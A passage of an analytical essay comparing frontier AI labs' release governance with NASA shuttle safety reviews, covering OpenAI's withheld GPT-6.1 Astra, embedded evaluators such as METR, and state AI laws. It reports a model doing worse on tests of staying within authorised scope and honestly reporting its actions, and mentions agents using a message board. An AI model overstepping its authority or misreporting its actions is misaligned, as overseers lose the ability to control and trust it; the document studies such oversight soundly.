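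Anthropic revises its standard more openly than Marshall handled the O-rings. Aldrich and Moore never knew about Mulloy's waivers. Anthropic's revisions need the board's approval and appear in a public list with reasons, which makes changes to the standard easier to argue about. Still, a staff member who objects to a model can cite only the current rule, and the people who want to release the model can propose the next version. The shuttle's tank project used a similar way to avoid waivers in 2005 with its "Verification Limitations Document".

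### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a new version planned for October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model fell short on safety. According to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. One tested whether it stayed within what it was authorised to do, and the other tested how it reported its actions.

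OpenAI itself carried out every step in the table. It set the standard, ran the tests, judged the results a failure and withheld the model. Jain gave the reasons, but it isn't clear from the coverage who made the decision. She may have blocked the release, or advised Sam Altman to block it, or the research leaders may have agreed with her from the start.

OpenAI's published rules do not settle this. The Preparedness Framework gives the company's leadership the final decision, but its thresholds concern what a model can do, and these tests were about how it behaved. The guidelines with the vetoes came out on the same day as the news and cover training runs rather than releases.

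The decision is good evidence that a poor result on a safety test can stop a valuable product at OpenAI. It is weaker evidence about the safety staff's authority, because nobody outside the company knows whether they had to overrule anyone. NASA took the riskier course after the STS-121 review but left a much better record of who had objected. The public knew that O'Connor and Scolese had voted no, and Griffin had to explain why he was flying anyway.

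The comparison with an earlier model also has a weakness. If OpenAI used the predecessor's score as the passing mark, the test would keep models from getting worse but accept whatever the predecessor did. NASA made this mistake with foam loss after STS-87.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI credit for its "seemingly unilateral" decision to scrap Astra 6.1, but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it. He asks for more than the Columbia board did, since the board was content for NASA's own engineers to hold the authority as long as they were outside the shuttle programme. But NASA was a public agency, and the board also wanted it to report to Congress every year on the reform's progress.

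### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six people from METR now had much the same access as its own employees. The company cannot block what they publish, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask it to delay publication.

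Evaluators who work in the building every day address the Columbia board's worry that a visiting panel sees only what it thinks to ask about. METR's short investigation of the Hugging Face attack did not cover May, when OpenAI's staff first saw the agents' message board. Someone with standing access might have heard about the message board then.

Anthropic's arrangement seems better suited to finding a problem nobody has thought of, because an agreed scope can leave out the area where the problem is. OpenAI's involves more organisations, which may notice different things. METR will also be able to compare two competing companies from the inside, which no shuttle contractor or safety officer could do.

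The evaluators have part of two of the duties the Columbia board asked for, since they can analyse risks and check a company's claims about its models. They can't set a standard, refuse an exception or make a company treat a result as a problem, and neither agreement, as announced, lets them stop a release. Anthropic compared the METR staff to examiners who work inside banks, but bank examiners work for a regulator that can order the bank to change, while METR can only tell people what it found.

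Publicity still gives the evaluators real power. NASA's safety staff in 2003 had neither the means to do their own analysis nor the right to publish it. But publicity works slowly, and a company that can ask for a delay may get one when the warning would be most useful. The evaluators also have access because the companies chose to give it, and they depend on employees to speak frankly with them. One of the researchers OpenAI dismissed in October had been its technical contact for METR.

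Anthropic's policy also provides for a separate outside review of its Risk Reports, but that review has a similar timing problem. Reviewers get the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so their verdict will usually arrive after the chief executive and the officer have decided. The company says it will try to move the review earlier. It must commission a review only if the trustees ask for one, or if a model can automate AI research and the public report leaves out too much for an outsider to judge it.

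About once a year, another outside firm checks whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures. This check has some value, but Challenger's Flight Readiness Review also followed established procedure.

### What the law adds

Three American states have made some of these voluntary practices legal requirements. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (by the law firm Morrison Foerster, 2026) describe the main requirements.

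| Law | In force | What it requires of large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | A published safety framework, protection for whistleblowers, incident reports within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | A published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Independent audits every year, starting in 2028 |

California's whistleblower protection addresses what happened to McDonald and Boisjoly, whom Thiokol moved to other jobs after they testified. It makes objecting less risky for employees, but managers can still overrule them. It also helps most when everyone agrees on what an employee may disclose, which was in dispute when OpenAI dismissed three researchers.

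The reporting deadlines require companies to tell outsiders about an incident, whereas in 1986 the news could go no further than Marshall. But someone must first decide that there has been an incident, so the company's power to decide what counts as a problem still matters under these laws. OpenAI took until 19 July to recognise how serious its agents' behaviour was, and a 72-hour deadline would have made little difference before then.

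The laws also rely on standards that the companies write. GovAI notes that the voluntary frameworks were a foundation for the rules in California, New York and the European Union. OpenAI now has a second document for legal purposes, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains that the Preparedness Framework will continue to define OpenAI's own approach to the most serious risks and may use different definitions from the law. A legal duty to publish a framework makes a company's promises visible but doesn't determine how strict they are.

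If Illinois's audits cover only whether a company followed its own framework, they will repeat what Anthropic already commissions. They would come closer to R7.5-1 if the auditors could also judge whether the framework was good enough. Even then, an annual audit would review decisions the company had already made, and none of the duties in the table determines who must approve a release.

### Why executives keep the final decision

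Anthropic's main argument is that if one careful company stops while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful company will lose its ability to do safety research. An authority with no responsibility for the schedule might refuse a release without weighing that risk. NASA didn't have this problem, because no competitor would have flown a less safe shuttle while it waited.

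The argument may be correct, but a lab can make it for every release, and it grows stronger as the race gets closer. Griffin made a similar argument about the shuttle schedule in 2006, but he also had a plan for saving the crew. Anthropic's nearest equivalent to that plan is its promise to meet the stricter standard if it has a clear lead, or if all its serious competitors can also make a strong safety argument. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether either condition applies.

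The companies also think the science is too young for fixed rules. In 2024, Anthropic stopped asking its board to approve tests in advance because, it said, its most accurate tests changed too often for this to be practical. OpenAI doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complexity. Anthropic adds that no well-established organisations exist to review its reports from outside. These are good reasons not to copy the Navy's extensive written requirements, but weaker reasons to let executives make the decision, since uncertainty about the tests makes it more important that the person interpreting them has nothing to gain from the result.

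Anthropic writes that the best arrangement would probably be a different one, in which third parties decide which developers must make a safety argument and whether the argument is adequate. That would be an independent authority for the whole industry, which no company can create alone.

Some of the gaps in the table, however, have nothing to do with competitors. A company could have its board appoint the head of safety, set the safety budget and approve any dismissal without delaying any model. It could also write down who makes the decision when the head of safety and the chief executive disagree. Otherwise its head of safety may hold the position without the authority, as George Rodney did at NASA.
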